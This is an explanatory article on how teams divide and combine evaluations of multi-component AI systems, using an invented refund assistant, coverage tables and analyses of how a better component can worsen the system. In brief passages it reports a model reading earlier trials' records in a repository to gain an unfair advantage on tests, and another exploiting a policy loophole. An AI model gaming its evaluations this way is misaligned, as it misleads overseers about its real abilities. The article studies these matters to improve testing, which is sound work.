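# Evaluating AI systems whose components are tested by separate teams

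## The parts of an AI system and the tests each team runs

A multi-component AI system is a product whose behaviour results from several parts working together. The central part is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue the text it receives. The other parts include a search component that fetches documents, filters that stop harmful text, standing instructions, and software tools that let the model do things like look something up or send a payment. Often a different team builds and tests each part. Evaluation is the testing of the whole system, or of one part, against stated criteria. Teams that share this work have to decide who tests what and how to combine their results, because every part can do well on its own test while the customer still gets a wrong answer.

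Researchers often call such a product a "compound AI system". *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, defines this as a system with multiple interacting components and notes that people use the term interchangeably with "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline". A second survey, *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), excludes a model that has only had extra training, since training refines the model without connecting it to anything else. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) represents the system as a graph in which each node is a module and each arrow runs from one module to another that takes its output as input.

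*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that uses them. On that definition, the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, is part of the system but not the model. The same is true of a database that the product searches. Filters can fall on either side of the line between the model and the rest of the system, because some are hand-written rules and others contain trained parameters of their own. A team can therefore change how the product behaves by rewriting the system prompt, without changing the model, and earlier tests of the model will not show the difference.

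### A refund assistant

An invented example makes the division of work easier to follow. A retailer runs an assistant that handles refund requests, and four teams supply its parts:

- The model team supplies the base model, which reads the request and decides what to do.
- The search team supplies the retriever, which finds the relevant passages of the refund policy.
- The safeguards team supplies the safety filter, which checks the customer's message on the way in and the assistant's reply on the way out.
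- The product team supplies the harness, the software around the model that provides the system prompt, manages the context (the text in front of the model at a given moment) and runs the tools.

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The filter lets the message through, the retriever returns the policy on damaged goods, and the harness passes the message, policy and system prompt to the model. The model requests the order record, checks the customer's identity and calls the refund tool. Its reply then goes through the filter to the customer.

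Another product team at the same retailer runs a coding assistant for the company's own programmers. The assistant has its own harness and doesn't use the refund policy, but it relies on the same base model and filter. The base model and filter are shared components, which are parts that two or more products or teams depend on. The two product teams are their consumer teams.

### Why the work is divided

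Some of the division follows from the technology. Engineers can train a single neural network end to end because a training signal passes back through all its layers. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* points out that compound systems contain parts that no such signal can pass through. A search index and a payment tool are examples. This makes it tempting to improve the parts one at a time.

Testing is also split because it requires different kinds of expertise. Someone who can tell whether a search engine ranks documents well may not know whether a refund complies with consumer law. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on existing language models. Fifteen described ongoing work with domain experts, such as lawyers who check legal accuracy. One interviewee, a researcher on a legal-document product, described "four levels" of evaluation by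 different people: the employer worried most about invented facts, the vendor and the users probably cared about other things, and the technical staff handled the settings. Nineteen interviews are too few to establish how common this arrangement is, but they do show that the people involved may mean different things by a good result.

The parts also change at different speeds. In the invented company, the search team updates its index every Monday, the product team edits the system prompt several times a week and the model team releases a new model each quarter. A single test at the end of the quarter would come too late for most of these changes. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends automated tests on every model upgrade and every change to an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps). According to the guide, teams with such tests can upgrade to a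 stronger model in days, while teams without them face weeks of work. Anthropic sells models and gains from quick upgrades, so the guide may overstate the difference.

Many companies buy parts from outside suppliers, so the division between teams is also contractual. Sun and colleagues warn that a model that has passed rigorous safety assessments may still behave in ways its supplier did not intend once another company adds components to it. They describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers, not the underlying model, because it found that the components they had added elicited the behaviour. Buyers also have to find out what the supplier tested. Commercial suppliers often sell a model, filters and a system prompt together as a "model", so a published safety result may apply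 to the whole bundle when the buyer uses only part of it.

There is a case for having someone other than the builder do some of the testing, because a team that overlooked a kind of request while building its part will probably overlook it again while writing the tests. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue for shared ownership on grounds of accountability. They say that evaluations of agents encode how much risk a company accepts and when a system may act on its own, so ownership "cannot sit solely with engineering teams". Their argument concerns who should answer for these decisions and does not measure how much teams overrate their own work.

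### Test cases, graders and kinds of evaluation

Testing vocabulary is fairly settled, and most of the definitions below follow Anthropic. A test case is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success, and each attempt at it is a trial. Teams run several trials because a language model can answer the same request differently each time, and a customer who needs a refund gets only one attempt. The chance of succeeding in every trial falls as the number of trials grows, so an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials passes three in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the attempt, and a test suite is a collection of test cases with their grading rules, meant to measure a given capability or behaviour.

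One test case can have several graders. For a support agent that must handle a frustrated customer's refund, Anthropic's guide sketches four:

- A check of the final state looks for a processed refund and a resolved ticket.
- A check of tool calls requires that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and sent a confirmation.
- A limit on length allows ten turns of conversation.
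- A second language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to the policy it had looked up.

Testers check the final state because an assistant can write "your refund is on its way" when the payment database contains no refund. But a grader's result doesn't always settle whether the assistant did well. In a flight-booking test, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although its solution served the customer better. A retailer might not want an assistant to use loopholes in its refund policy, so someone needs the authority to decide what counts as a pass.

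A component evaluation tests one part on its own inputs and outputs, whereas a system evaluation tests the assembled product on the task its users bring. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare these to unit tests and integration tests in ordinary software. An integration test is closer to real use but does not identify the part that broke. The researchers want both kinds of evaluation, and the interviews in *Results-Actionability Gap* give a practical reason. Of the 19 interviewees, 17 had trouble turning results into improvements, partly because a low score could come from the prompt, the retrieval settings, the model or a mixture of these.

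Evaluations also differ in what they test. A capability evaluation tests what a system can do, and Anthropic advises starting with tasks the agent mostly fails, so that there is room to improve. A safety evaluation tests whether a system causes, permits or helps with harm. A regression evaluation tests whether a new version still handles what the old version handled. Its pass rate should stay close to 100%, and any drop is a warning. Once the assistant reliably solves a hard capability case, the team can move that case into the regression suite.

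These two distinctions are independent, so the safeguards team can run a safety evaluation on the filter alone, and the product team can run one on the whole assistant. All the cases in the table are invented.

| Kind of evaluation | Test case for the refund assistant | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Component (retriever) | "Can I return opened headphones after 20 days?" | The current rule on opened electronics is among the five passages that the retriever returns |
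| System | A simulated customer reports a broken kettle that cost €60 | The payment database shows one refund of €60, and the identity check came before it |
| Capability | A customer returns two of five items from an order with a discount and a part-payment by voucher | The assistant refunds the correct amount to each means of payment |
| Safety | A caller asks for a refund on a stranger's order and gives a plausible story | The assistant pays nothing and reveals nothing about the order |
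| Regression | A customer repeats a request that the retailer has already paid; the last version refused correctly | The new version also refuses a second payment |

A test suite needs cases where a component should act and cases where it should not. If the safeguards team tests its filter only on fraudulent messages, a filter that blocks everything gets a perfect score. The suite also needs messages from angry but honest customers, which the filter should let through. Anthropic had the same problem with web search in its own product, and the team had to test for searches the model should make as well as searches it should skip.

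### What component scores say about the system

Suppose the search, model and product teams each test their part on the same 1,000 refund requests, and each part passes 950. (All figures in this calculation are invented.) A request succeeds only if the retriever finds the right rule, the model draws the right conclusion and the harness carries it out. Suppose also, for now, that the filter lets all 1,000 requests through. How many requests does the assistant get right?

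Each of the three parts fails on 50 of the 1,000 requests, and the system's pass rate depends on how much those failures overlap. If no two parts fail on the same request, 150 requests go wrong and the system passes 85%. If all three fail on the same 50, it passes 95%. If failures are independent, meaning that one part's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, the pass rates multiply, giving 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, or 85.7%.

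The general rule is short. Write f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the failure rates of the three parts:

largest of (f₁, f₂, f₃) ≤ failure rate of the system ≤ f₁ + f₂ + f₃

The upper limit cannot exceed 100%. If the parts fail independently, the result is close to the worst case, because rare failures seldom coincide by chance. Two parts that each fail on 5% of requests would both fail on only 0.25%, or two or three in 1,000.

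Averaging the three scores gives 95%, which is the highest pass rate the system could have. With ten parts at 95% each, the average would still be 95%, but the system's pass rate could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, and would be about 60% if failures were independent. To guarantee 95% for the assistant however the failures overlap, the three failure rates must add up to no more than 5%, so each part would need to pass about 98.3% if all three are equal. If the filter wrongly blocks 20 honest requests, the system's minimum pass rate drops from 85% to 83%.

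Where a real product falls in the range depends on why its parts fail. A rambling message about two different orders may cause both the retriever and the model to fail, which moves the system towards 95%. Weaknesses specific to one part, such as a harness that stops when the payment server is slow, move it towards 85%. The teams can't work out how much their failures overlap from the three percentages, but they can count the overlap by comparing their lists of failed requests.

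The calculation depends partly on each team testing its part on the inputs that part receives in use, which may not happen. Suppose the model team gives the model only the correct policy passage, but the retriever in the live product returns five passages, including the correct one. Both parts pass their tests, but in use the model reads all five passages and applies the wrong one. Neither team has counted that failure, so the system's success rate can fall below 85%.

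The harness around a model can make a large difference to its score. Gorinova and colleagues, who work at the company Tessl, list nine leaderboard entries from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. All nine use the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, in different harnesses, and their scores run from 58.0% to 79.8%. Leaderboard entries are not a controlled experiment, but the gap is almost 22 points, and every margin of error given in the table is below three. A model team that reports a score for "the model" is therefore reporting its score in a particular harness, which may not be the one the product team uses.

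The other assumption, that no part repairs another's error, is sometimes false. For example, the retriever returns last year's policy, but the model detects the old date and searches again, and the customer gets the right refund. The search team records a failure even though the assistant handled the request correctly. The system can therefore do better than its weakest part and pass more than 95% of requests.

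Only running the assembled assistant on the 1,000 requests would settle the matter, and none of the four teams has that job yet. The product team is the natural candidate because it deals with the customers, but the safeguards team would probably not want to leave the fraud cases to it. Any result would also apply only to the versions of the parts that were tested. The refund assistant will get a new index on Monday, and next quarter it and the coding assistant will get a new base model at the same time. The teams still need to decide which tests to rerun after each update and who runs them.

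## Dividing the suites among teams and finding what none of them covers

At the invented retailer, each team tests the part it builds, so nobody tests the assembled refund assistant. However the company divides the work, it has to decide who writes the test cases, who runs them, who may see them and who can stop a release when they fail. Each test suite also needs a suite owner, the team that decides what the suite contains, how to grade it and what counts as a pass. Without a suite owner, two teams can disagree about whether the assistant failed on the same refund.

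The table compares three arrangements. A company can combine them and use different ones for different suites.

| | Each team tests its own part | A central group owns the infrastructure | A group outside development tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the cases | The team that built the part | Mostly product teams and subject experts | The outside group |
| Who runs them | The same team | Product teams and experts, on shared infrastructure | The outside group |
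| Who sees them | The same team, and others if they ask | Everyone who contributes | The outside group; developers get a summary |
| Who can block a release | The team, for its own part only | Whoever the company names | Managers or reviewers who receive the group's results |

### Each team tests its own part

The people who built a component usually know how it tends to break. If the search team notices that its new index has split a table of return periods in two, it can write a test case and run it the same day without asking anyone. If the test fails, the people who can repair the index find out immediately.

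The difficulty is with failures that belong to no single part. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) reports interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, only six of them big technology companies. The study is partly out of date, because the interviewees' most common complaint was about training data, which a retailer that buys a finished language model does not have to supply. Their accounts of testing depend less on the technology of the time.

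Model teams almost always measured the accuracy of their own models. Several told the interviewers that their responsibility ended when they delivered a model tested for accuracy, and that they had no part in planning tests of the whole product. In several organisations the product team hadn't planned such tests either, and at most tried the product out ad hoc. Some established software companies gave the job to a quality-assurance department that had never tested a machine-learning product. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any telemetry (automatic records of how a product behaves in use), so the rest had little chance of noticing later what the tests had missed.

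The study cites interviewees at five organisations for the model teams' view and interviewees at five others for the product teams' lack of a plan. It therefore shows each half of the gap at several organisations, but does not show both halves at any one of them.

Nahar and Lewis also found a likely reason for the gap. Model teams rarely received requirements beyond accuracy and data security, and did not feel responsible for testing speed, memory use or fairness. In one organisation, the product and model teams had assumed different inputs and discovered this only late, after much back and forth. The researchers recommend that the product team be responsible for testing the whole product and plan the work with the other teams. That seems sensible for the refund assistant too, although the interviews cannot show that companies that do this release better products.

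### A central group with many contributors

Anthropic reported in January 2026 that it had tried several ways of maintaining its test suites. It judged that the most effective was to have dedicated evaluation teams own the core infrastructure while product teams and domain experts contribute most of the cases and run the evaluations themselves.

One good reason to centralise the infrastructure is that a central group can make every trial start from a clean environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of earlier trials left in the code repository. A fault like that can distort many suites at once, and a team that specialises in search may not think to look for it.

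Writing cases takes a different kind of knowledge. Anthropic encourages product managers, salespeople and staff who look after customers to submit cases, using its coding product, Claude Code, for the technical part. At the retailer, a clerk who sees the same odd claim three times a week could add it to the suite. Anthropic's standard for a good case is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. If the clerk and a colleague disagree about whether a customer should get her money back, the policy is probably unclear, and the company learns this before the assistant has to decide.

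Coverage, however, depends on who contributes. People submit cases about problems they know, so a failure that no department considers its own may never get a test case. Managers may also assume that the evaluation team is responsible for the results because it owns the infrastructure. Anthropic insists on "clear ownership" of each suite but doesn't explain who can stop a release. Developers can also see the cases used to test their work, so they can tailor a prompt to pass those particular cases, perhaps without meaning to.

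Anthropic's account is a company's opinion of its own practice. It doesn't describe the arrangements that worked less well or give figures for the faults each arrangement caught. Anthropic also builds the model and the products around it, so its product staff can talk to the people who trained the model, while the retailer may have only a supplier's support line.

### A group outside development

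A held-out test set consists of test cases withheld from the team whose work they are used to evaluate. Google's guide *Evaluate model and system for safety*, last updated in November 2024, bases one of its four kinds of safety evaluation on such test sets.

Developers use development evaluations throughout training to see how close the model is to its launch criteria. Assurance evaluations are for governance and review. A group outside the model development team runs them, usually at the end of a major milestone or training run, on datasets that Google manages strictly. These evaluations cover Google's safety policies and dangerous capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks. The guide also includes red teaming, which consists of less structured attacks by specialists, and external evaluations by independent experts.

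After an assurance evaluation, only "high-level insights" go back into training. To see why, suppose the assistant fails 40 of 500 held-out fraud cases (invented figures). If the developers receive the 40 cases, they can fix just those, and the next score will be poor evidence of how the assistant handles fraud outside the suite. If they learn only that the assistant is weak against impersonation, they have to improve how it handles impersonation in general.

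Less feedback also makes problems harder to fix. Most of the product builders interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* struggled to make improvements based on ordinary scores, and a summary would contain even less information.

Errors in test cases can also go unnoticed when the cases are hidden. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research results. One of its researchers found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. A development team that sees only the score can't find such errors, so an outside group that keeps its cases hidden needs one of its own members to read the failed attempts.

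Google's published terms for its evaluations have changed since the guide. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the latest Gemini model had gone through development and assurance evaluations, but the company had not yet published the model card, which reports the results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists development evaluations, human and automated red teaming, and ethics and safety reviews before release, but doesn't use the word "assurance". Google describes the list as incomplete, so it may still run assurance evaluations internally.

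Red-teaming specialists, at least, still work outside the model development team and send it high-level findings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card, from July 2026, places them in the company's Trust & Safety organisation, and the September card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, describes the same separation.

All three models also had to meet launch thresholds for child safety set by expert teams. These thresholds are the closest thing in the cards to a blocking evaluation, a test whose failure stops a release. The Gemini 3 Pro card doesn't identify who would have stopped the launch. Its content safety section gives figures only for automated development evaluations and describes the outside specialists' results in words, so it provides less detail about the more independent tests.

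These specialists still work for Google. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot in August in which outside organisations, including the Singapore AI Safety Institute, test a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a protected computing environment. Google cannot see the testers' prompts, and the testers cannot see the model's weights. This addresses an old dilemma in which either the evaluators had to share their questions or the company had to share its model. The announcement comes from Google and reports no test results, and the pilot uses Google's own cloud product.

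A retailer can get some of the benefit by keeping the fraud cases in a folder that the developers cannot open. The company's payment-fraud department would be a better choice to keep the folder than the safeguards team, because it builds no part of the assistant. The safeguards team is independent of the model and the harness, but the fraud cases also test its filter.

Neither Anthropic's guide nor Google's compares the faults that different arrangements catch, and Nahar and Lewis studied collaboration problems, not how releases turned out. A company therefore has to choose by weighing the arguments for each arrangement. For the refund assistant, they support a mixture in which the teams that make frequent changes control the component suites, the infrastructure is shared, and held-out cases cover the few failures that cost the most. Even this mixture can leave a failure that no suite tests.

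### Failures at the boundary between teams

*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) is a more recent analysis of who owns such failures. Iyer modeled three kinds of team and did not observe real ones: an ordinary software team, a hybrid team, and an "AI-native" team whose systems carry out many steps without human approval. For each team, Iyer asks whether its alarms would detect a given failure, whether someone has the authority to contain the failure, and whether the failure has a clear owner. Each answer scores 0 to 2, and a total of 2 or less out of 6 counts as low coverage.

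None of the software or hybrid teams' failures had low coverage, but five of the AI-native team's 15 did. Iyer separately scored five more failures that arise where one team's variable output enters another team's software. Median coverage of these failures was low when the receiving software treats the output as certain and high when it allows for variation.

Suppose the retailer's filter also sends the harness a fraud score between 0 and 1, and the harness refuses a refund when the score is above 0.8. After the safeguards team updates the filter, the average score of honest customers stays at 0.4, but their scores vary more and some land above 0.8. The score still arrives in the right format, so the harness reports no error. The safeguards team sees figures within its normal range, while the product team sees more refusals and spends a week looking for a bug in its own code.

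Iyer gives this pattern a score of 1 out of 6. No alarm goes off and nobody is responsible for the problem, though the team that made the update can withdraw it by hand once someone has found the cause. Even then, somebody has to find and pay the customers the assistant has already refused.

Iyer's remedy is to name owners for what lies between components as well as for the components themselves. What lies between them includes the agreed behaviour of each tool, an agent's chain of actions and the boundary between two teams. In the model, naming these owners removes all five cases of low coverage among the AI-native team's 15 failures.

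This result is weaker than it sounds because Iyer assumed that AI-native teams have no owners for these things. Iyer acknowledges this and shows that the main finding disappears without the assumption. A panel of three senior engineering managers recognised 90 of the 94 items they rated, which suggests that the failures are realistic but doesn't establish how often they happen. Two of the three also doubted that teams would adopt the proposed remedy for the boundary.

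In one of the public cases that Iyer collects, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. The airline had argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The ruling doesn't show how Air Canada divided its testing, but it means that a company can be liable for a wrong answer even if no team considered that answer its responsibility.

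### How component measures relate to harm

Published research gives little evidence that good component scores reliably mean fewer harmed customers, so giving every component a suite and an owner may not be enough.

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviews proposals for measuring whether AI systems follow eleven ethics principles, such as fairness, privacy and transparency. The team searched two large libraries of computing research for papers from January 2017 to August 2023, and added others through citations and expert recommendations. At least two researchers screened each of 1,618 papers. The team extracted 791 measures from the final set of 257 papers.

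For each measure, they recorded the part of the system it examines, the property it measures, the hazard that a bad value would indicate, and the harm that might follow. A hazard here is a condition in which some property of the system has left its expected range and could lead to harm, which is what people then experience. For example, it is a hazard when a filter begins to miss fraudulent messages, and a harm when a customer's refund goes to a stranger.

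Of the 791 measures, 453 (57.3%) assess the model, 337 (42.6%) its output, 201 the interaction between users and the output, and 128 the data. One measure can fall into several groups, so the counts add up to more than 791 and can't be used to work out how many measures assess only one component. Still, Rismani and colleagues conclude that most measures target isolated components and that only a small subset deal with how components affect one another. Most measures of a full system concern sustainability, such as its total energy use.

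The team found no case of researchers empirically tracing a component-level measurement to a harm users experienced. Component measures may still be useful. A fraud filter that catches more fraud may well save customers money, but the filter's score alone doesn't show whether it does.

Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion for judging the result. A team cannot use a suite to block a release until somebody has decided which score is too low.

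The review stopped collecting papers in February 2024, so it largely predates assistants that make payments through tools, and it covers academic proposals rather than companies' private suites. Sorting measures into hazards and harms takes judgement. Two researchers coded the first 100 separately and agreed on a common approach, and the lead author then coded most of the rest. The retailer can't infer from the review that its own suites miss harm, but it has reason to begin its inventory with what could happen to customers before asking which tests it has.

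### Mapping the suites, step by step

A coverage table connects harms and required results to the suites that test for them. A company can draw one up in five steps:

1. List the components and the connections between them.
2. List the harms to prevent and the results that the product must achieve.
3. Enter the suites that test each of these.
4. Mark every entry that has no suite, no owner or no power to block a release.
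5. Assign an owner to each test that crosses components.

The list of components has to include parts that the engineering teams don't build. The refund assistant has a model, a retriever, a filter and a harness, but it also relies on the order records, the payment server and the refund policy, which the customer-service department writes. The connections show what passes from one part to the next. The policy document goes into the search index, the harness gives the model passages from the index, and the refund tool sends the model's payment requests to the payment server.

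For the second step, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, is more systematic than a meeting at which people name everything that could go wrong. Such a meeting will produce a useful list, but probably one made up mostly of component failures. STPA treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control, which can happen even when no component has failed.

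An STPA analysis starts with the losses the company wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what can give orders to which part and what information comes back. In the refund assistant, the model can order a payment, and it relies on the order record and the policy passages to decide whether it should. For each order the analysts ask how it could be dangerous, using four prompts. Applied to "pay a refund", these give the following:

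- The order does not come when it should: a customer with a broken kettle gets nothing.
- The order comes when it should not: the assistant pays someone who has no right to a refund.
- The order comes too early, too late or in the wrong sequence: the assistant pays before it has checked the customer's identity.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long: the assistant refunds the part paid by card and stops before the part paid by voucher.

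Finally, the analysts look for circumstances that could produce each dangerous order. The assistant might pay someone who has no right to a refund because the customer lied, the identity check failed, or the assistant applied a rule that the retailer has abolished. To investigate the last possibility, the analysts trace the connections back from the model to the passages, then to the index, and then to a document that none of the four teams wrote.

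The completed table for the refund assistant is an invented example. Bold type marks the gaps from step four, and the last column contains the decisions from step five.

| Harm or required result | Component or connection | Suite | Current owner | Can a failure block the release? | Owner after step five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The retriever finds the passage that answers the question | Retriever | Policy questions | Search team | Yes, of the index | Search team |
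| Angry but honest customers get past the filter | Filter | Customer messages | Safeguards team | Yes, of the filter | Safeguards team |
| The customer receives the refund owed | Whole assistant | Refund conversations | **None** | **No** | Product team |
| A stranger obtains a customer's refund | Filter, model and identity check | Impostor stories | Safeguards team | **No** | Payment-fraud department |
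| The assistant pays twice because the payment server was slow to reply | Harness and payment server | **None** | **None** | **No** | Product team |
| The refund on a discounted order is correct | Model and order record | Order arithmetic | **None**, since its author left | **No** | Product team |
| The assistant applies a rule no longer in force | Policy document and search index | **None** | **None** | **No** | Product team |

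The gaps need different repairs. Order arithmetic has good test cases, but nobody has updated them since their author left. The impostor stories have an owner who can block the filter's release but not the assistant's, even though a weak identity check could cause the failure. Moving that suite to the payment-fraud department gives it an independent owner, but managers still have to decide whether a failure will stop the release. Somebody has to write the first test case for the slow payment server.

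Each cross-component suite has one owner, even where several teams must help, because two owners could each wait for the other to act. The product team gets most of these suites because it assembles the assistant and can change the harness when parts don't fit together. Nahar and Lewis recommend roughly the same arrangement. The company should allow for the extra work when it plans the product team's time.

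### An outdated policy that every component handles correctly

The table's last row is the easiest one to miss. Suppose the retailer cuts its return period for opened headphones from 30 days to 14. The customer-service department changes the rule on the website, but nobody replaces the document the search team uses to build its index.

A customer writes on day 20 to ask for her €80 back. The filter correctly finds nothing suspicious in the message. The retriever returns the passage on opened electronics, the best match in the index. The model compares the "30 days" in the passage with the order date and correctly determines that day 20 is within the period. The harness checks the customer's identity and pays €80 once. Every component has done what its team built it to do, but the retailer has made a refund that its policy no longer allows. If 40 such customers write each week, the mistake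 costs €3,200 a week (all figures invented).

The existing suites do not catch this error. The search team's suite contains almost the same question, "Can I return opened headphones after 20 days?", but the team took the expected answer from the document in the index. The assistant relies on the same outdated document, so its wrong answer passes. The model team supplies the policy passage in each test case and checks only whether the model applies it properly. Even a test of the whole assistant would pass if the test's author had taken the expected answer from the old document.

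If the retailer had extended the period from 14 days to 30, the same fault would have been worse for customers. The assistant would have refused people who were entitled to a refund, and many of them would probably have believed it. The fault would also have been harder to notice, because overpayments appear in the retailer's accounts but a customer who accepts a wrong refusal leaves no obvious record.

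A useful test needs an expected answer from outside the chain it is testing. The customer-service department can provide one because it makes the rules. Before each rule change takes effect, it can send the product team a question and the new correct answer. The product team puts the question to the whole assistant, with the live index, on the day the rule changes. If the index still contains the old policy, the assistant fails, and the product team can have the document replaced before many customers with 20-day-old headphones write in.

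The same routine would help with other changes from outside the engineering teams, such as a new payment provider or a temporary holiday returns policy. It works only if the departments making these changes know about the table and tell the product team. The table records only that a suite exists and who is responsible for it, so a row can look complete even when its suite is poor. Someone still has to read the test cases and check that they would detect the harm named in the row.

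## How a better component can make the system worse

In the opened-headphones case, the assistant paid refunds in error because a document wasn't updated when the rule changed. Improving one part of a system can also make the whole system worse. Badly chosen targets make this more likely, but it also happens when competent teams share the same goal, because of how machine-learning components depend on one another.

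### Entanglement

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls this dependence entanglement. A machine-learning system mixes its inputs, so nobody can improve one of them in isolation. Suppose a model predicts fraud from the price of an item, the age of the account and the number of earlier refunds. If the retailer starts to record prices after discount and retrains the model, the weights on the other two inputs will probably change too, even though those inputs haven't changed. The paper sums this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and applies it to training settings and the choice of data as well as to inputs.

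Ordinary software limits such effects by dividing a program into modules with specified behaviour. A programmer can make a currency converter faster without affecting the invoices that use it. Sculley and colleagues point out that companies turn to machine learning exactly when they can't write the desired behaviour down as rules. The consumers of a learned component therefore come to depend on what it happens to do, including its faults.

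For example, a component might always estimate delivery dates two days too early, and a model trained on its estimates would learn to add two days. If the component's owner then fixes the error, the model will still add two days, so its dates will be two days too late for every parcel until somebody retrains it.

Engineers sometimes build such corrections on purpose. When they need a slightly different result from an existing model, they train a small second model to adjust its output, and later perhaps a third to adjust the second. Sculley and colleagues warn that this can end in an "improvement deadlock", in which a better version of any one model makes the whole system worse.

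A system prompt can act as a correction of this kind. In another invented case, the refund assistant's old base model approved doubtful claims too readily, so the product team added the instruction "If in doubt, refuse". The new base model is more careful and scores better on the model team's tests, but with the old instruction still in place, it refuses valid claims.

*Hidden Technical Debt* describes engineering experience and does not measure these effects experimentally. Its examples are also fairly easy to fix once someone finds the cause, since the owner can retrain the delivery model or delete the instruction.

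### Improvements that do harm even after retraining

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies a harder case, in which the parts that depend on the improved component have had the chance to adapt. It represents a system as a directed graph of models joined by arrows, like the one in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*. A model is upstream of the models that depend on it, which are called downstream models.

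Each model has its own fixed test set and measure of error. One team replaces its model with a version that does better on the same test. The owners of the downstream models then retrain them by the same method as before to adjust to the new input. The replacement is a self-defeating improvement if at least one downstream model still does worse on its own test than before the change.

The arrows in the graph never form a loop. This simplifies the refund assistant, whose model can read an order record and then decide to search again. *Optimizing Model Selection* makes a similar simplification for systems that criticise and revise their own answers, by considering only one round of revision.

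### Where the additional error comes from

Wu and colleagues divide the downstream model's error into parts, each of which can grow when the upstream model improves. To see how, suppose the retailer adds two components to the refund assistant. A receipt reader extracts the date, price and item from a photograph, and a claim checker, a small trained model, uses them to decide which claims a clerk should examine. Four error rates matter (all figures are invented):

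- A is the lowest error rate that any checker could reach with all the information in the claim, including the photograph: 2%.
- B is the lowest that any checker could reach with the reader's output: 5%.
- C is the lowest that a checker of the type the retailer uses could reach with that output: 7%.
- D is the error rate of the checker that the retailer has actually trained: 8%.

The avoidable error is D − A, and it splits into three gaps:

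D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C)

B − A is the upstream error, C − B is the downstream approximation error, and D − C is the downstream estimation error. Here they are 3, 2 and 1 points, so the avoidable error is 6 points. Suppose we switch to a better reader, and after retraining B is 4%, C is 8% and D is 10%. The upstream error falls to 2 points, but the other two gaps grow to 4 and 2, so the avoidable error rises to 8 points. Since A does not change, D can rise only if at least one of the gaps widens.

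**Upstream error** grows when the new output contains less of what the downstream model needs. One reason is that the two models' errors are measured differently. If the reader is scored on the share of characters it reads correctly, a new version could score higher by reading shop addresses better, even if it confuses 1 and 7 in dates more often. The checker doesn't use addresses, and retraining it cannot recover the lost digits.

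The mismatch can also be in the data. Wu and colleagues describe an image model that learns to tell cats from dogs. A new version does this better by giving all dogs nearly the same internal description, which removes the differences a downstream model needs to identify breeds. They cite earlier research in which some training techniques made real image models more accurate on their original task but less useful for others.

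**Downstream approximation error** grows when the downstream model is too simple to use the better input. Suppose the checker can apply only one cut-off to the age of a purchase, and sends any older claim to a clerk. Receipts dated in the future are also suspicious. The old reader could not process them and recorded an age of 999 days, so the cut-off caught them by accident. The new reader correctly records −5 days, and the claim goes through. Retraining can move the cut-off, but no single cut-off separates normal receipts from both very old ones and future ones. With two cut-offs, the checker could use the new reader's output to catch both.

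**Downstream estimation error** grows when the downstream model could in principle use the better input but has too few examples to learn how. The old reader sorted items into four broad categories, and the new one sorts them into 60. If the checker is trained on 100 past claims, it gets only one or two examples of most categories and may learn a coincidence as a rule. More examples would help in this case.

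When a model draws on two upstream models, their **compatibility** matters as well. Suppose the retailer has two fraud checks and stops a claim if either of them objects. Of 200 fraudulent claims, the safeguards team's check catches 60 and the payment department's check catches a different 100, so together they stop 160. The safeguards team then introduces a check that catches 100, but they are the same 100 that the other check already caught. The team's score has risen from 30% to 50% while the share of fraud that the retailer stops has fallen from 80% to 50%. No new way of combining the two verdicts helps, because they are now always identical on the fraudulent claims. (These figures are invented too.)

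Sculley and colleagues had noticed the same danger in systems that combine several models' predictions. Such combinations often work well because the models make different errors, so an improved model can make the combination worse if its remaining errors resemble those of the other models. Wu and colleagues add a case in which two models' errors cancel out, so correcting one model exposes the other's errors. They admit that their diagrams may look contrived, but offer advertising as a plausible example. A model that predicts clicks and one that predicts purchases learn from related events, because a customer has to click on an advertisement before buying.

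### The experiment with cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues also tested a system of a kind that a self-driving car might use. It starts with two photographs of a street from cameras placed side by side. A first model estimates the disparity of each point in the left photograph, meaning how far the point has shifted in the right one. Near objects shift more than distant ones, so a fixed formula can turn disparity into distance:

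distance = constant ÷ disparity

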